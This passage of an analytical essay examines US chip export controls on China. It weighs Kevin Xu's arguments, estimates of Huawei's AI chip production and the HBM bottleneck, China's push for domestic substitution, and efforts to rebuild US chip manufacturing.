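China is further behind in computing power. In June, the Hudson Institute's Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, compared Huawei's production for the year with a far larger American figure. Feith advocates the controls, but others also see a large shortfall. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* nevertheless judged that China had enough GPUs to match a leading American training run of about 100,000. The scattered supply that Epoch AI described makes that harder, since one organization would need to control all the chips for the run. CSIS expected the shortfall to matter more by 2030, when a single leading model might need millions of GPUs.

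A simple formula shows how a large gap in computing power can produce a small gap in models:

Lag in years = ln(R ÷ E) ÷ ln(G)

R is how many times as much computing power the leader uses as the follower, E is how many times as efficiently the follower uses its own, and G is the factor by which the leader's computing power grows each year. Suppose, for illustration, that G is 4 and R is 8. The follower is then 18 months behind if both sides are equally efficient, and about eight and a half months behind if the follower is three times as efficient.

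Now suppose the leader would have had a twofold advantage without the controls. If the follower became efficient only because chips were scarce, it would have been six months behind anyway, and the controls added just two and a half months. If it would have been just as efficient without them, it would have been about three and a half months ahead, and the controls set it back a full year. The measurable lag is the same in both cases, so Xu's verdict depends heavily on the argument about DeepSeek's efficiency, which the size of the gap cannot settle.

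Other factors also affect the gap. On Lawfare, Xu said that Chinese companies must register new models or get them approved before release, and that ChatGPT could not have started under such a system. ChinaTalk held a live show with him in March 2026, *Why it sucks to work in AI in China*, and its description lists "less compute" alongside lower financial rewards, political constraints and a weak market for business software. Chinese labs are also short of money. In AI Proem's *Sovereign AI, Open Source, and the Gulf's Big Bet*, recorded in December 2025, Xu said that Zhipu and MiniMax each had revenue in the tens of millions of dollars and losses in the hundreds of millions. He expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $20 billion by the end of that year.

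The gap is smaller than the difference in chips would suggest, partly because chip controls don't stop Chinese labs from building on openly released models. Xu said in the same conversation that almost every Chinese lab had started by building on one of these, Meta's Llama.

In 2026 part of China's chip shortage came from Beijing's own import limits, which made it even harder to isolate the effect of the American rules. The 600,000 H200s reported to be in storage in Hong Kong have about as much computing power as four million H20s. That is roughly three times the number of H20s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered by April 2025.

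The most direct support for Xu's claim comes from people who have to work with fewer chips. Xu told ChinaTalk that, according to the most reliable leak from a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, DeepSeek's Liang said that the controls really hurt and that the company needed more chips. Liang was asking the government for help, so he had a reason to stress the problem, but he had little reason to invent it, since admitting it also gave Washington an argument for keeping the controls.

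## What the controls push China and the United States to do

The export controls may also help the Chinese chipmakers they were supposed to hold back. When a US ban removes the foreign supplier, Chinese buyers turn to domestic chips, and their spending funds better chips and software. If this pattern holds, each round of controls reduces the harm the next one does to China.

Xu has stated only parts of this argument openly. He told Frazier and colleagues that nobody should expect China to "lie down flat", and pointed to Huawei's progress. In August 2025 he wrote in Interconnected that Chinese chip designers were starting to build for DeepSeek's models instead of chasing Nvidia, and that a complete Chinese supply chain for AI might follow.

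The steps about money and later bans come from other writers. ITIF, a Washington think tank, published *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) five days before the October 2023 rules. The paper argued that every dollar an American company earns in China pays for American research and is a dollar that a Chinese rival does not get. It also argued that by pushing China towards self-sufficiency, Washington had given up leverage it might need if China attacked another country.

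Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* applied the chain to Huawei, which used its protected home market to expand research, raise output and improve its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry* reported that Huawei's rotating chairman had thanked the United States, but Huawei has an interest in persuading Washington that the controls backfired.

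### Who buys Chinese chips

In October 2025, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. The US government was only partly responsible. As Fortune (2025) reported, Chinese regulators had by then told companies not to buy the chips Nvidia was still allowed to sell.

Chinese suppliers held 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast in August that domestic products would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year. The two figures cover different markets, so they do not show that Chinese suppliers' share doubled. The investment research firm Bernstein expected Huawei alone to hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia's share to fall from 39%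 to 8%, according to ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026).

A rising domestic share can also mislead. Suppose a country buys 500,000 domestic chips and 500,000 foreign ones. If foreign sales drop to 55,000 and domestic sales stay the same, the domestic share rises from 50% to 90%.

Revenue is better evidence that money is reaching Chinese designers. Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips, reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan (about $400 million) for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times the figure a year earlier. The growth was from a very small base, and the total was less than a tenth of what Nvidia wrote off on the H20. Investors expected further growth, and according to Xu, Cambricon's shares rose 20% one day and 11% the next after DeepSeek commented on its choice of number format.

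Beijing is also forcing some buyers to switch. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* reported that data centres built with state funds have had to use only Chinese AI chips since November 2025. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign parts. A rule requiring 50% domestic sourcing, first tried in Shanghai, now applies nationwide. These orders guarantee customers for Huawei and Cambricon whether or not Washington licenses Nvidia's chips.

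In December 2025, Chris McGuire, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis of Huawei, thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 to negotiate for something better. Washington then offered the H200, and Beijing restricted that too. Bargaining may have played a part, but it no longer looks like the main explanation.

### Software as a way around hardware

Xu traces China's effort to depend less on American companies back to open-source software, code that anyone may download, use and change. He told Frazier and colleagues that Chinese companies adopted it in the early 2000s to catch up quickly. Alibaba and others built their systems on it to stop paying American vendors for proprietary products. Around 2020 China's industry ministry set a goal of two or three globally recognised Chinese open-source projects by 2025. Xu told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek would now count towards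 that goal.

Chip manufacturing is harder to copy. In the same interview, Xu described how SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, tried to catch up with TSMC and Samsung. With the help of state subsidies, it hired Liang Mong-song, who had worked for both, and used his reputation to attract staff and equipment. The controls don't affect the subsidies, but they make the equipment much harder to get.

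In an August 2025 post, Xu considered whether better software could make up for weaker hardware. DeepSeek had said that its new number format, UE8M0 FP8, was for Chinese chips due out soon. FP8 stores each number in eight bits instead of the usual 16 or 32, which saves memory and makes data quicker to move but loses precision. Blocks of these numbers share a multiplier that restores their scale. UE8M0 stores this multiplier using all eight bits for the exponent, so the multiplier can only be a power of two, which simple circuits handle easily.

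UE8M0 itself saves little space. If 32 numbers in FP8 share one multiplier, the numbers take up 256 bits. An ordinary 32-bit multiplier brings the total to 288 bits, while a UE8M0 multiplier brings it to 264, about 8% less. In a 16-bit format, the numbers alone would take up 512 bits, so most of the saving comes from FP8, which DeepSeek had already used for V3 on Nvidia's chips.

Xu's stronger point was that DeepSeek had given Chinese chip designers a common target. They had been trying to match each new Nvidia product without access to the factories that make Nvidia's chips. Now they could aim to run DeepSeek's next model well, which was a clearer and more achievable goal. If models trained in the new format turned out well, he wrote, SMIC's 7- and 5-nanometre processes "may just be enough", even for large training runs. He had previously expected SMIC to need years just to meet Chinese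 demand. He also warned that DeepSeek's bet could "fail spectacularly".

Part of what Xu expected has happened. Huawei's chips did not support FP8 when he wrote, but its Ascend 950 does. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China set out to test in August 2026. A run of that size would begin to fill what Xu called a big gap among Chinese chips, but it would not show that Chinese factories can supply everyone else.

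### A policy older than the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. Caixin's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025) says China turned to self-reliance in 1999 and sped up the effort in 2018. CSIS likewise says self-sufficiency was already a top industrial policy before Washington imposed controls on the telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. Lifting the chip controls would therefore probably not end the effort.

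But the older policy had trouble getting companies to buy Chinese chips. Its Made in China 2025 plan aimed for 40% of the chips used in China to be made there by 2020. The actual share was 16%, according to *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), from the research institutes IGCC and MERICS. Most companies kept buying foreign chips while they could. The controls gave them a reason to switch, which government targets had not done, so the policy's long history does not refute the chain.

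Caixin reports that revenue grew 156% at Chinese chip designers and 144% at manufacturers between 2018 and 2024. That is roughly 16% to 17% a year. More than four of those six years came before the October 2022 rules, so the totals cannot show how much the rules added.

### Machines and memory

Supporters of the controls reply that money and customers do not help Huawei much if no Chinese factory can make enough good chips, and that the limits on chipmaking equipment and HBM target chip production.

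Huawei's own plans show the difficulty. Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) reported that the company published a three-year roadmap for its Ascend chips in September 2025, and that its chairman said it would rely increasingly on clusters of weaker chips. Two versions of the Ascend 950 were due in 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. McGuire noticed that the 950 would have a lower TPP than its predecessor, the 910C. He suspected that Chinese factories were struggling and that TSMC had made most of the 910C's silicon.

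Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in its 2026 study of the roadmap. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each, probably to improve yield.

McGuire had made a middle and a high forecast of Huawei's production, and Epoch AI has since made its own estimate:

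| | McGuire, middle case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei AI chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 | under 4% in 2026 |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as McGuire's middle case assumed. His high case, which he called very aggressive, matched that estimate. Huawei's share of computing power was still close to his forecasts because Nvidia also makes far more chips, and each one is far more powerful.

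Both expect Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both started from the two companies' published plans. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, so he is also judging the policy of an administration he served in.

Huawei's higher revenue has so far led to more chips, but not better ones. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, and a 950 about half. If every Ascend chip made in 2025 was a 910C, as McGuire's forecasts assume, Huawei's output of computing power will grow by about 38% in 2026, while its number of chips grows by 88%.

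Researchers disagree about what limits China's AI chip production. MERICS stresses SMIC's capacity because every Chinese AI chip company depends on it. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. Epoch AI considers HBM the tightest limit for now. It estimates that there will be enough Chinese HBM for only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, and that another 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled memory and the remaining 750,000 will use a slower kind.

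The stockpile should run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's computing output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This is good evidence that the HBM controls are breaking the chain, at least for a few years. But Chinese memory makers are expanding, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

After that, the equipment controls matter more. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, but SMIC's next process will probably fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain will have to come from bigger dies or more of them in each package, and both make defects more costly. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

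Chinese buyers may still not go back to Nvidia, because a chip can be far behind the best and still be worth buying. If the better version of the 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, they offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, which is often what matters in inference. ITIF argued similarly in 2023 that SMIC's poor yield mainly raises prices, which the Chinese government is happy to subsidise. Paul Triolo told AI Proem in 2026 that the question of whether China can catch Nvidia is too narrow, because the controls have pushed China to improve chips, tools, packaging, memory and software together.

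Selling Nvidia's chips might slow that effort, though Beijing's import limits make this doubtful. The sales would also give Chinese AI developers a large, immediate gain in computing power. McGuire considered a scenario in which China bought three million H200s in 2026. Those chips would have more than three times the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output for the year.

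### Parts for chipmaking machines

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concluded that the main effect of the equipment controls had been to speed up the use of Chinese equipment and products. Beijing reportedly told companies to buy Chinese machines even when foreign ones were better.

In July 2025, the White House responded to this effort by proposing to restrict parts. A Chinese company trying to build a lithography machine may still need foreign components, and the proposal would make them harder to buy. Xu wrote in Interconnected that the restrictions would be "quite an escalation" and would go against the friendlier mood between the two countries, whose negotiators were due to meet in Sweden the following week. He also stressed that the proposal was a recommendation, not yet policy.

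Restricting parts could delay Chinese machines by years, because makers of precision components are hard to replace. It would also give Chinese toolmakers a reason to develop domestic parts suppliers, just as the chip controls gave Alibaba and ByteDance a reason to look at domestic chips.

### The neglected American side

Xu is also concerned that the controls distract Washington from investing in American industry. In the Lawfare interview he said there had been an "overemphasis" on keeping technology from China and too little thought about investing at home. His example was Intel, which he called a national champion that was continuing to flounder. Its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, left on the day BIS announced the December 2024 rules. Xu thought that making more chips at home would also help other American industries, such as electric vehicles and batteries.

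Xu's claim about Intel's results was better supported than his claim about neglect. Washington was subsidising Intel while restricting China. Congress had set aside $39 billion for chip factories in the CHIPS Act of 2022, and less than a week before the interview the Commerce Department had awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion of it. Xu did not explain how weaker controls would have helped Intel. ITIF's argument about lost Chinese revenue is one possible explanation, but it fits companies short of customers better than Nvidia, which could sell nearly every chip it could get made.

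By July 2025 Xu sounded more hopeful, at least in the headline of a subscriber-only post about Intel's new chief executive, "Lip-Bu Tan: the Tiger Dad Intel Needs" (Xu, 2025). In August the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel by turning grants it had already promised into shares, and in September Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in the company. Intel was one of Xu's two largest holdings that quarter, so he stood to gain from the kind of support he had called for.

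Xu welcomed Nvidia's April 2025 plan to make its Blackwell products in Texas and Arizona, but wrote in Interconnected that the "Made in America" label would depend entirely on Taiwanese companies passing on their knowledge. He noted that four of Nvidia's five manufacturing partners, TSMC, Foxconn, Wistron and SPIL, were rooted in Taiwan. The fifth, Amkor, is based in Arizona and has Korean origins. The Taiwanese companies would have to hire and train American workers, deal with unions and find local suppliers. Foxconn and others had done similar work for Apple in India, which by then made 20% of all iPhones.

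Xu also corrected Donald Trump's description of the plan as a $500 billion investment. Nvidia had promised to produce up to $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure, not to spend that much on factories. Nvidia intended to use its own robots and simulation software in the plants, and Xu thought the plan might be America's best chance of getting a fully automated factory of its own. He worried that workers who had voted for Trump in the hope of factory jobs would feel cheated.

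In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but it still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. The same month, Intel said its newest Arizona factory was producing chips on 18A, its most advanced process. In December, Xu told AI Proem that only the United States and China had a grasp of every layer of AI, from power and chips to applications, though to different degrees. For chips, the United States still relied heavily on Taiwanese factories and Korean memory.
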